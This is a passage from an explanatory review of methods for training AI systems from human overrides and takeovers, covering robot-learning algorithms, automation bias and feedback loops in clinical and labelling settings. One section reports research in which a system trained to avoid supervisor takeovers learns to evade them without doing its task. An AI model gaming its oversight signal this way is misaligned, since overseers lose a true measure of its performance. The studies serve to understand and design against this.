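Singh and colleagues would check the model against patient outcomes, a test that doesn't depend on explaining anyone's choices. They would hold some cases out of training and, once the skill scores and treatment values settle, check whether the model's preferred actions are associated with better outcomes in those cases. If they are associated with worse outcomes, the researchers would discard the model and start again with stronger initial assumptions about who is skilled. In the heart-failure example, a model that had wrongly learned to prefer referral should fail this test if patients do worse while they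 wait for a cardiologist.

Singh and colleagues keep the outcomes out of training so that the check stays separate from the clinicians' opinions. The check still relies on a normative assumption, because someone has to decide which outcomes count as success. Counterfactual outcomes are also a problem. If clinicians refer their sickest patients, referral will appear to cause harm even when it helps. Singh and colleagues say the check needs methods for estimating cause and effect, and that without them the model could be confidently wrong.

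Starting again could also weaken the test. If the hospital retrained the model 20 times and kept the first version that passed, that version might have passed by luck. The hospital would need to reserve another group of cases for a single final test.

### Borrowing labels where experts agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues learn from experts' decisions where the experts are consistent and from recorded outcomes elsewhere, without scoring individual experts.

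Suppose the invented hospital's doctors admitted 39 of the 40 patients whose records showed a fever after recent chemotherapy. Only one went home, so we can learn almost nothing from the outcomes about how dangerous discharge would be for the others. The method would label those 39 patients as needing admission. De-Arteaga and colleagues first proposed this in 2018 for cases where experts nearly always make the decision that prevents the outcome from being observed. The later version also covers cases where the recorded outcome leaves out part of what the experts care about.

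In most organisations only one expert decides each case, so researchers can't measure agreement directly. De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the expert's decision from the record.
2. Find the cases where the model is at least 95% sure of the decision and the expert did make it.
3. Estimate how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more.
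4. Keep the cases where no expert has a noticeable effect, or where the influence is spread across many experts who mostly push the prediction the same way.

The last two steps guard against mistaking one person's habit for agreement. If one night doctor sees nearly all the patients with a certain complaint and always admits them, the model will confidently predict admission, even though other doctors might disagree.

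De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the combined labels are closer to the true aim, on average, if the experts' decisions match that aim more often than the recorded outcomes do in the cases where the method uses the experts' decisions as labels. The method provides no way to confirm that this condition holds.

The method also can't teach the tool what doctors know from information missing from the record. If their decisions depend on a missing fact, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners, patients with the same record will receive different decisions, and the method won't find agreement. In the earlier example, the doctors admitted half of the 100 patients who had recently fainted, so the method would fall back on the recorded outcomes, which put their risk at 4% when it was really 12%.

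### Simulated experts with good and bad habits

To test the method, De-Arteaga and colleagues simulated 20 experts deciding which emergency patients needed priority. They used real patients' vital signs but invented the experts' decisions, so they knew the correct answer for every patient. The recorded outcome was whether the patient was hospitalised. Patients who were over 65 or in severe pain also needed priority, even if they were never hospitalised.

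They measured success by the probability that a model would rank a random patient who needed priority above one who didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The experts were very accurate about most patients but poor at recognising younger patients who would need hospital care despite not being in pain. A model trained only on outcomes scored 0.796. Models trained only on the experts' decisions scored between 0.425 and 0.547, depending on how the experts erred. Training on the combined labels gave a score of about 0.86 in every version. The experts' decisions could improve the model even when they made a poor training set on their own, because the method mostly used the correct ones.

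In another set of simulations, the experts wrongly turned away women who needed priority.

| Simulated bias | Outcomes only | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| Half the experts turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All the experts turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All the experts turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

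The method withstood a strong bias as long as the experts' decisions weren't nearly unanimous. When every expert turned away every woman, the method treated their agreement as a sign of expertise and did much worse than using outcomes alone. Real experts may rarely share such an extreme prejudice, but a formal rule that excludes a group could have the same effect.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often a model selects each group before and after the labels are combined. In the simulation where the method failed, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the others. A large shift is a warning but not proof of bias, since the original labels may have been unfair to one group.

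### The child-abuse hotline

The researchers also tested the method on 46,544 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, from before the county introduced its risk model. The recorded outcome was again removal from the home, this time within two years. They also tested the models on two outcomes not used to train any of the models: whether the social worker who visited found the allegations substantiated, and whether the family was offered services.

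A model trained on the call workers' decisions was much better at identifying substantiated cases and families who were offered services than one trained on removals, but much worse at predicting removal. Compared with training on removals alone, training on the combined labels considerably improved results on the first two outcomes and kept most of the accuracy on removal. Among the highest-scoring quarter of calls, 50.0% involved a Black child with the combined labels and 48.8% with removals alone, so there was little sign that using the workers' decisions had added racial bias.

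These results cover only calls that led to an investigation, because the outcomes of the others are unknown. The two new outcomes are themselves judgements by people in the same child-welfare system. If social workers shared the call workers' mistaken beliefs, they might substantiate the same cases and offer services to the same families, which would make the borrowed labels look better than they were.

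## Training a system from takeovers that may be mistaken

A call worker makes one decision about each call, whereas someone supervising a robot or a self-driving car can step in at any moment, steer for a few seconds and hand control back. A *takeover* is an override in which a person temporarily takes control from the system.

A takeover supplies three pieces of evidence: when the person stepped in, what they did, and what happened next. Suppose a car drifts towards a tree and the safety driver brakes hard just in time. The timing suggests that the car had made a mistake, though it may have done so several seconds earlier. Braking avoided the tree, but a gentle turn of the wheel would have been better if it had come sooner. The undamaged car shows that braking worked, but not that the car would have crashed otherwise, because nobody can observe what it would have done without the takeover.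 Training methods differ mainly in which of these pieces of evidence they rely on.

### Copying the correction

The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains a policy to predict what a person would do in each state. A state is the situation at one moment, such as a camera image and the position of the robot's arm. Small errors compound because an arm that reaches slightly too far left ends up somewhere the person never demonstrated, so the policy's next prediction is likely to be worse. If the policy makes such an error at one step in 1,000 and never recovers, it will on average spend about 5 steps of a 100-step task off course and about 19 steps of a 200-step task, so doubling the task's length roughly quadruples the number of steps off course.

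DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, lets the learned policy act, asks an expert what they would have done in the states it reaches, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. In theory, the damage from its mistakes then grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But it is awkward to ask a driver what they would have done at each moment of a journey someone else was steering. In HG-DAgger, a later variant by Kelly and colleagues, the person takes over whenever they see fit, and the system copies what they do while in control.

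Both versions treat the person's action as the right answer, so even a perfect copier would perform only as well as the person. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, express the guarantee for DAgger as

copier's shortfall ≤ person's shortfall + δε / (1 − γ)

A shortfall is the distance from the best possible performance. ε is how often the copier chooses differently from the person, and δ is how much worse an action has to be before the person steps in. The discount factor γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. More accurate copying reduces the second term but not the person's own shortfall.

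A poor supervisor can even make a system worse. Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated supervisors of known skill, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. On a task where a one-legged robot hops forward, behaviour cloning from a small set of good demonstrations scored 65, while HG-DAgger with takeovers by a supervisor who scored about 15 ended at 25.

### Copying a by-product of the decision

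A system trained to copy a driver can learn the wrong rule even if the driver makes no mistakes. If the camera's view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the system can predict the recorded braking almost perfectly from the light alone. But when the system is driving, the light stays off until it brakes, so the system never brakes.

This mistake, learning a by-product of the expert's decision instead of its cause, is known as *causal confusion*. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that it occurs in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings. Because of causal confusion, giving a copier more information can make it perform worse; the car, for example, would have been safer if its camera couldn't see the dashboard.

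The invented hospital could make the same mistake if its records included the time staff requested a bed. Doctors request the bed after they decide to admit a patient, so a tool trained on those records would predict their admissions very well but would be useless for a patient who had just arrived.

Testing on more records of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the light and the braking always occur together in them. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a remedy from de Haan and colleagues. They first train policies that rely on different possible causes, then run targeted tests to find the right one, either by letting the policies act or by asking the expert. For the car, they could ask the driver what to do when the light is off and a pedestrian is in the road. Takeovers can supply some of these tests without anyone planning them, since a car that brakes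 only when the light is on will soon force its driver to step in.

Asking an expert is not always possible. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) instead varies a task's starting conditions and uses the results to hide confusing inputs from the system learning to imitate. The evidence so far comes from two simple simulated tasks.

Causal confusion also occurs when systems learn a reward instead of copying. The survey describes research in which systems learned a reward from people's comparisons of robot movements. They still confused causes with by-products in three tasks, even with many comparisons.

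### Treating a takeover as a penalty

Luo and colleagues' own method, RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback), starts from the idea that people often find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. A driver who slams on the brakes before a collision is right that something has gone wrong. But the car should learn to avoid such situations, not to slam on the brakes. RLIF therefore uses this rule:

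reward = −1 for the system's last action before a takeover, and 0 for every other action

The method then applies reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to find the policy that collects the most reward over time. The penalty also affects earlier actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that leads to a penalty ten steps later has a value of about −0.90, and one that leads to a penalty 100 steps later, about −0.37. So the car can learn to stay in its lane. The person's own actions remain in the data as experience to learn from, but the method doesn't assume they were good.

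In the hopping task, RLIF scored 108 with the same weak supervisor with whom HG-DAgger had scored 25. In a two-legged walking task with a supervisor who scored about 20, RLIF scored 103 and HG-DAgger scored 12. Luo and colleagues also had a person supervise a real robot arm. After about 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 test attempts, and after seven rounds of training it unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts.

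These results depend on the supervisor stepping in at the right time. The simulated supervisors used one policy to act and a separate, often much better, estimate of value to decide when to step in. When the weak supervisor in the walking task stepped in at random instead, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 19, because good and bad actions were both penalised and avoiding the penalties had nothing to do with walking. When Luo and colleagues improved the supervisor's judgement but left its own walking just as poor, the score rose from 34 to 67 to 103. RLIF still needs a person who can judge when to step in, even if that person can't do the task well.

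Random timing did little harm when the supervisor walked well, with a score of 107. This may be because nobody can take over from a person who is already in control, so the person's actions never incur a penalty and the system may learn to prefer them.

The theory behind RLIF is less reassuring than the experiments. Luo and colleagues prove that the system's shortfall depends on the smaller of two others, the shortfall of the person's actions and that of the standard the person judges by. But the proof assumes that the person would never take over from a system that acted as they do, which hardly fits someone who judges well but acts badly.

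RLIF's weaker assumption also helps only when the system can choose among many actions. A car that shouldn't have kept going straight could have steered, slowed down or changed lanes. The invented hospital's tool can advise only admission or discharge, so penalising it for advising discharge amounts to labelling admission as right.

### Avoiding takeovers without doing the task

A system that learns only to avoid takeovers may find an easier way to avoid them than doing its job. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft to land. Its supervisor stopped it only when it came down too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the craft learned to stay away from the ground.

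Whether a system can learn a task just by avoiding takeovers depends on how much behaviour the takeovers rule out. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, the only way to avoid being stopped is to do the task perfectly. If the supervisor objects to just one action in one situation, almost any behaviour will pass, including doing nothing useful. Most supervisors fall between these extremes, and they may be strict near danger and relaxed elsewhere.

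Pronovost and colleagues' solution, called RIFT, starts from a policy that already has some idea of the task, for example from behaviour cloning. The system then minimises

expected takeovers + ω × departure from the starting policy

where ω is a small positive number. Among all the ways to avoid takeovers, it prefers those closest to what it was already doing. The starting policy was trying to land, so the retrained craft lands too, but more slowly.

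RIFT also handled imperfect timing better than RLIF. With no delay, RIFT landed successfully 99% of the time and RLIF 62%. When each takeover came 32 steps late, RIFT still landed 99% of the time and RLIF 1%. Missed takeovers did little harm to RIFT, which still landed 95% of the time when the supervisor overlooked 99% of the moments that called for one. False alarms were worse because each one ended the attempt, so the system got no data on what came next. When 99% of otherwise good attempts ended in a false alarm, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's.

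The starting policy has to contain information that the takeovers don't. Pronovost and colleagues trained one only on takeovers, and it succeeded nearly half the time, but RIFT couldn't improve it. Their supervisors were all simulated and could stop the system but not show it what to do. The experiments therefore don't show how often real people's takeovers leave this much room for evasion.

### What people do when they take over

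In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people with experience of controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. The 24 runs contained about 200,000 steps, of which people controlled about 40,000. To grade each action, the researchers trained a strong policy for each task and used its estimate of how quickly the action would lead to success.

The robot's actions at the moment of a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, but its recent progress had stalled or gone backwards. A rule based on progress over the last few steps caught 61% of the takeovers in held-out test data, compared with 45% for a rule based on the quality of the current action. However, a person took over in only 17.5% of the cases the progress rule flagged. The researchers say participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making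 too little progress. If participants had been told to do this, the finding partly reflects their instructions.

This complicates training with RLIF, which penalizes the last action before a takeover. If people react to a stall, that action may be no worse than the ones before it, and the method must infer from many takeovers where the trouble began.

The corrections were also mediocre. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. After a person's corrective action, the task would take 3.16 times as many steps on average as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations, so people did worse when rescuing a robot than when doing the task from the start. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from its goal.

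Some of these corrections may have been better than their grades suggest. A person might grasp an object from the left when the strong policy had learned to grasp it from the right, and the action would get a low grade even though both methods work. This is a small example of how hard it is to separate aims from errors. It is also a reason not to copy corrections too closely, because a robot that mixes two good methods may carry out neither.

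### Rewarding the correction without rewarding the mistake

Q-OIL, the method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on these findings, treats a correction as a suggestion. During training, the robot earns a small bonus for each action the person takes, on top of the reward for completing the task. The bonus encourages the robot to try similar actions, and the task reward then determines whether those actions were any good.

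A simple version of this idea would backfire by teaching the robot that getting stuck leads to reward, because reinforcement learning values an action partly by what follows it. Suppose the bonus is 0.025 per step, the discount factor is 0.99 and completing the task is worth 1. A 20-step takeover then earns about 0.46 in discounted bonuses. The blunder that caused the takeover leads directly to those bonuses, so its estimated value rises by about 0.45, nearly half the value of completing the task.

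Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two estimates of the value of each action:

task estimate = task reward + γ × task estimate at the next step

optimistic estimate = task reward + bonus + γ × task estimate at the next step

The robot uses the optimistic estimate to improve its policy. Both estimates take the value of later steps from the task estimate, which never includes a bonus, so a bonus raises only the value of the action that received it. Each of the person's 20 actions gains 0.025, and the blunder gains nothing. In a test on a 20-by-20 grid, a learner with a single estimate spread the bonus over every square it had visited and got stuck before reaching its goal.

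The bonus also loses influence automatically as the robot improves, because people step in less often and a smaller share of the training data carries a bonus. A separate term weakly trains the robot to copy the corrections, which helps early on.

Four people then supervised training with six methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL did best. HG-DAgger made some progress but copied the poor corrections too closely, and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. On three tasks with a real robot arm and one supervisor, Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of the comparison methods, and it needed almost 30% less human effort.

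The researchers also used it to improve a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. A two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. It succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, while the strongest alternative, which combined copying with reinforcement learning, never did. When the robot had to pour coffee beans from a test tube, it succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the alternative, a gap that could be due to chance.

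Distrusting corrections helps little when the corrections are excellent. In simulations with a perfect supervisor, HG-DAgger was competitive with Q-OIL. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest supervisors.

### When people step in late

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, treat the person's actions as correct but possibly late. A supervisor may be distracted, or may wait to see whether the system recovers. The supervisor is likely to wait longer as the system improves. The system then learns from the corrections how to get out of serious trouble, but not how to avoid it.

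An obvious approach is to treat every action in the last few seconds before a takeover as bad. In a simulated highway task, a car trained with a method of this kind crashed or left the road in every test. Zhu and colleagues tried both short and long windows, and think the longer ones mix safe actions with unsafe ones.

Their method instead asks the supervisor to say roughly how late each takeover was, on a four-point scale. A 1 means the system had made a minor mistake, and a 4 means it had crashed or the person could no longer prevent a crash. The labels allow comparisons between stretches of driving. Suppose someone who tolerates errors up to level 3 took over during one stretch, and someone who tolerates errors up to level 2 didn't take over during another. The errors must have exceeded 3 in the first stretch and stayed below 2 in the second, so the first was worse. If the levels were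 reversed, nobody could tell which stretch was worse, because errors above 2 and errors below 3 may be the same size. The method uses many such comparisons to learn a penalty for each action, and the system learns to avoid actions with high penalties as well as to copy the person.

With human supervisors on the highway task, the resulting policy crashed or left the road in 34% of tests, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. It also drove slightly more slowly. Its failure rate rose to 58% when the researchers replaced the supervisors' own labels with the level of lateness they had asked the supervisors to aim for. In a task with a busy junction, the advantage over HG-DAgger was small, at 40% against 45%.

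Prompt takeovers would still be better than late ones. In a simulated walking task, HG-DAgger scored 4,165 when it learned from prompt takeovers and 3,344 when it learned from the same amount of data from late takeovers. Zhu and colleagues' method scored 3,863 with the late takeovers, although the scores varied by about 300 points in either direction.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) tries to get people to step in sooner by showing the supervisor the robot's planned movement in the real workspace before the robot makes it. When the person takes over, the system pairs the planned movement with the one the person made from the same position. The pair shows which movement the person preferred, but not what would have happened if the robot had carried out its plan. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second system to decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control,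 with the human supervisor as a backstop.

### When the operator fumbles

Taking over a humanoid robot is harder than nudging a robot arm with a hand-held controller, because the operator has to match the robot's whole body and both hands through a headset and motion-capture equipment. At first, even skilled operators hesitate, pull a hand back or spend time adjusting to the robot's posture.

*ROVE* (2026) divides each episode into three stages: the robot acts alone, the operator adapts, and the operator makes steady progress. Every step subtracts 1 point, so faster is better, and a failure by the robot on its own subtracts 500. An episode with a takeover incurs the same 500-point penalty at the end of the adapting stage, so everything before that point, including the operator's fumbling, is treated as leading up to a failure. If the penalty came at the start of the takeover, the fumbling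 would be treated as part of a successful rescue.

ROVE also estimates how well things could go from a given state, rather than how well they go on average. Suppose half the episodes that pass through a state finish 20 steps later and the rest finish 100 steps later. Counting −1 per step, the average value is −60. ROVE gives more weight to outcomes that beat the current estimate than to those that fall short. At a ratio of 9 to 1, the estimate becomes −28, close to the −20 of the faster half. The system then labels as good the 30% of action sequences that most improve on these estimates, and learns to favour them whether they came from a person or the robot.

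Over three rounds of training, the robot's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing marks from a whiteboard, and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied all the operators' actions, did worse on both tasks than the policy that had learned only from the original demonstrations, and its movements were often hesitant. The evidence for where to put the penalty is weaker. With other settings equal, moving it to the start of the takeover reduced successes from 13 out of 20 attempts to 10 out of 20.

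### Keeping only what succeeded

Estimating the value of every action is difficult, and bad estimates can make training unstable. *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with Hi-ORS, a method that discards every failed episode and trains the robot to copy the rest, including those in which a person took over. If a bad correction leads to failure, the robot does not learn from it.

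After 1.5 hours of training with human corrections, a real robot arm picked up a moisturiser and inserted it into its base in 80% of attempts. Without the corrections it never succeeded, because it produced hardly any successful episodes to learn from. Success also has to be judged accurately. When a trained classifier replaced people in labelling episodes as successes or failures, the rate fell to 60%. Lu and colleagues think the classifier sometimes mistook a rescue in progress for a success. Each rate comes from only ten attempts.

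The filter doesn't identify which part of an episode led to its success. If the robot almost drops the moisturiser and a person saves it, the episode counts as a success, and the robot copies the near-drop along with the rescue. Q-OIL's two estimates are meant to prevent this. Hi-ORS relies on other episodes, where the same mistake led to failure or never happened, to make the mistake rarer in the training data.

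### Choosing a method

| Method | Use of the moment | Use of the corrective action | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Starts copying | Copies it as correct | None |
| RLIF | Penalises the system's last action | Keeps it as experience | None |
| RIFT | Penalises the system's last action | Doesn't need one | None |
| Zhu and colleagues' method | Adjusts for lateness | Copies it as correct | Treats a crash as the latest kind of takeover |
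| Q-OIL | Starts the bonus | Encourages it and copies it slightly | Rewards completing the task |
| ROVE | Waits until the operator has adapted | Favours it if its estimated value is high | Rewards fast success |
| Hi-ORS | None | Copies it if the episode succeeds | Decides which episodes to keep |

Each method's developers ran the tests that favour it. RLIF easily beat HG-DAgger in its developers' simulations but lost to it in Q-OIL's tests with people. Much of that difference may come from the rule that determines when a simulated supervisor steps in. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that changing this rule changed the ranking of the methods, and that only their progress-based rule reproduced the ranking they had obtained with people. The choice of method should therefore depend more on which evidence is reliable than on the published scores.

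If the organisation can reliably tell whether the task succeeded, it should judge the system's behaviour by success and use takeovers to speed up learning. Hi-ORS is the simplest option when people can label each episode and the robot, with help, succeeds fairly often. Q-OIL or ROVE makes more sense when the corrections are clumsy and episodes mix good and bad actions. For a warehouse robot, checking success may only require checking that the parcel is in the box. A care robot could help someone out of bed but frighten or hurt them in the process, and a system that learned only from task completion would not learn to avoid this.

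If the organisation knows only when takeovers happened, as with an emergency stop button, a penalty is the natural choice. The organisation should combine it with a starting policy that already attempts the task, as RIFT does. It should also ask supervisors how late they took over, and test the system on the task itself, because a fall in takeovers could mean that the system has improved, that it has learned to avoid the difficult parts, or that its supervisors have stopped paying attention.

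If an organisation has only the corrections, with no measure of success and no reason to trust their timing, it can do little except train the system to copy them. The system will do about as well as the people it copies, or worse. The organisation can choose skilled operators, remove the first few seconds of each takeover and hide inputs that only reflect the operator's decision. It should also keep the old policy until the new one has outperformed it in a trial, which requires measuring success at least once.

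## How the system's advice changes the overrides it later learns from

When an organisation deploys a retrained system, people see its new advice before making the decisions it will learn from next. Suppose the invented hospital's doctors get used to their tool and accept its advice without really looking for half of their patients. They now override it for 20% of the patients who would have an event at home and 9.6% of the rest, half as often as before. Out of 1,000 patients, they admit 100, including 8 of the 40 who would have an event at home, and send the other 900 home.

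Eight more endangered patients have gone home, but the hospital might conclude that the tool has improved because the doctors' agreement with it has risen from 80% to 90%. An acceptance used to lower the estimated risk from 4% to 3%, and now lowers it only to 3.6%. If the doctors stopped looking altogether, they would agree with the tool every time and their acceptances would provide no evidence. The remaining overrides still have a likelihood ratio of 2.1, because each one comes from a doctor who looked, but there are half as many.

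*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. It makes acceptances poor training data, because a system that counts each one as an endorsement is partly learning from its own earlier output.

### Labels that move towards the suggestion

This can happen even when people are careful. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators labelled the topics in transcripts, with or without suggestions from a large language model. On average, their labels matched the model's 43.9% of the time without suggestions and 71.5% of the time with them.

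*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 410 online workers labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston. Workers who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them. They felt more confident than those who worked alone, but they were no faster. Both groups failed simple checks of understanding about equally often, so the assisted workers hadn't stopped reading. When the researchers used the assisted labels as the correct answers, the model's measured accuracy rose significantly, although its answers hadn't changed.

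Many of these quotes had several defensible labels, so people weren't necessarily wrong to adopt a reasonable suggestion. But the labels could no longer show what people would have chosen on their own, which is what anyone testing the model against those labels wanted to know.

### Physicians who could see the results

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether people correct bad advice once they see how patients fare. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

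In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Share treated: "high sensitivity" | Share treated: "low sensitivity" | Rated effectiveness: "high" | Rated effectiveness: "low" | Correct rating |
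|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug worked | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug was useless | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

For the "high sensitivity" patients, both ratings are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have been judging the drug by how often treated patients got better, without subtracting how often untreated patients did. In the first experiment they left only about three "high sensitivity" patients untreated, so they had little to compare with. The shortage of untreated patients can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment they left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and still rated a useless drug at 47.

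The false labels also produced results that seemed to support them. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 48% of the others would recover, only because the physicians treated more of the first group. A hospital that checked the labels by comparing recovery rates would conclude that they worked.

Some of the physicians' trust was reasonable. They had no other information about the patients, and nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental. With so few patients, recovery rates in two identical groups could easily differ by 14 percentage points by chance, so a physician who began with confidence in the AI could sensibly have kept some of it. But chance would favour each group equally often, so it can't explain why the average ratings differed by about 20 points. The experiments also had no comparison group in which a human colleague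 supplied the labels, so they don't show that physicians trusted the labels because they came from an AI.

### Teachers who left harsh marks alone

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and varied whether they said the mark came from a colleague or an AI. The teachers also saw a list of which of the pupil's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise that deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw one that deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

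When the original mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the original came from a colleague, and 1.6 points away if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the original mark was too lenient, the source made no detectable difference, but teachers corrected less well overall, and their final marks were 1.8 to 1.9 points from the fair mark.

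Goulas and colleagues think harshness makes an AI look competent. The evidence is weak, because they asked about competence only after the teachers had marked the exercise, and on average teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague. Deference to harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

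The teachers had the right answer in front of them, so a lack of information doesn't explain their errors. The results also suggest that a hospital should separately measure how well its doctors catch bad advice to admit patients and bad advice to discharge them.

### A tool that got worse

In November 2026, *npj Digital Medicine* published a trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) reports that the researchers lowered the AI's accuracy from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them mentioned that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

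These figures also imply that the physicians changed their behaviour more than their reports suggest. In the last stage the AI was always wrong, so every correct answer was an override, and the physicians must have overridden it at least 58% of the time. In the first stage they were right in 81% of cases, which would have been impossible if they had overridden the AI more than about 29% of the time. Their override rate therefore at least doubled, although few reported that anything had changed. Someone monitoring that rate could have noticed the failure sooner than most of the physicians did.

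The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so completely.

### Giving up on a good system

People can also make the opposite mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast how well business students had done, using the students' application data. A statistical model with the same data made smaller errors. Participants first saw the model's results on 15 students, their own results, both or neither. They then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or their own.

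People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 people across five studies who saw both the model and a human forecaster perform, 83% saw the model do better, yet the group was still among the least likely to choose it. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.5 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, did little to lower people's confidence in themselves.

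This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people trusted a faulty AI for too long. One difference is that errors were easier to see in Dietvorst and colleagues' study, where participants saw each forecast next to the true result, than in Vinas and colleagues' study, where physicians had to compare recovery rates across dozens of patients. People may overreact to a visible mistake, as some bail judges did to a single violent arrest, and still miss a pattern. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had to accept or reject the model for all ten forecasts, so the study doesn't show how they would have handled advice on one case at a time.

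This kind of distrust changes how strongly an override suggests that a patient is in danger. After a widely discussed failure, doctors at the invented hospital might override the system to admit more patients of every sort for a month, and each of those overrides would be weaker evidence of danger than usual.

People can also combine advice badly with their own information without rejecting it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. A hospital makes the same mistake if it trains its tool on acceptances as if they were independent of the tool's advice.

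### Never finding out

Some people override a good system indefinitely because they never see the evidence that would change their minds. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) mathematically model a person who supervises a machine and learns whether it was right only when they act, for example by performing a biopsy. They call this *verification bias*. In some conditions, the supervisor keeps overruling the machine regularly and never settles whether it is better than they are. In others, the supervisor may wrongly conclude that the machine is better.

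At the invented hospital, doctors can check the tool's advice to discharge a patient only by following it. Suppose 50 new doctors with no prior dislike of algorithms each follow that advice for their first ten patients, and give up on the tool if two or more come to harm. If each patient has a 4% risk of harm, about three of the 50 doctors will give up through bad luck. If they then admit everyone the tool would send home, they will never see the uneventful discharges that would have restored their confidence.

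### How good advice can disappear

A system that learns from overrides can get stuck in the same way. Singh and colleagues describe how this could happen in an organisation whose clinicians have learned to send too few heart patients to a cardiologist:

1. The system recommends referral for certain patients, and the clinicians override it.
2. Retraining lowers the system's estimate of the value of referral.
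3. The system recommends referral less often, so clinicians have fewer chances to accept it or override it.
4. Some patients who needed a cardiologist get worse. The records show that their condition deteriorated, but nothing connects this to advice the system no longer gives.
5. The next round of training contains hardly any new evidence about referral, so the estimate stays low.

Suppose a clinic's system makes 1,000 recommendations a month. Clinicians override 70 of its 100 recommendations to refer and 90 of the 900 that give routine advice, an override rate of 16%. After retraining, the system recommends referral for only 10 patients and gives the other 90 routine advice. If clinicians override each kind of advice at the same rate as before, they will reject 7 of the 10 referrals and 99 of the other 990 recommendations. The overall override rate will fall below 11%, which the clinic would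 probably report as progress.

Singh and colleagues point out that the other usual checks would also look normal. The system's estimates would be consistent with one another, and its scores for the clinicians' skill would have stabilized.

### A perfect record for the wrong model

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how far wrong a model can go when it decides which outcomes anyone records. Their proof uses a simple example, which can be put in terms of a lender. There are two kinds of applicant, A and B, and everyone would repay. A makes up 90% of applicants. The lender's model contains a single number, θ, which can't be negative, and it predicts these chances of repayment:

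A: 1 / (1 + e^θ)

B: 1 / (1 + e^−θ)

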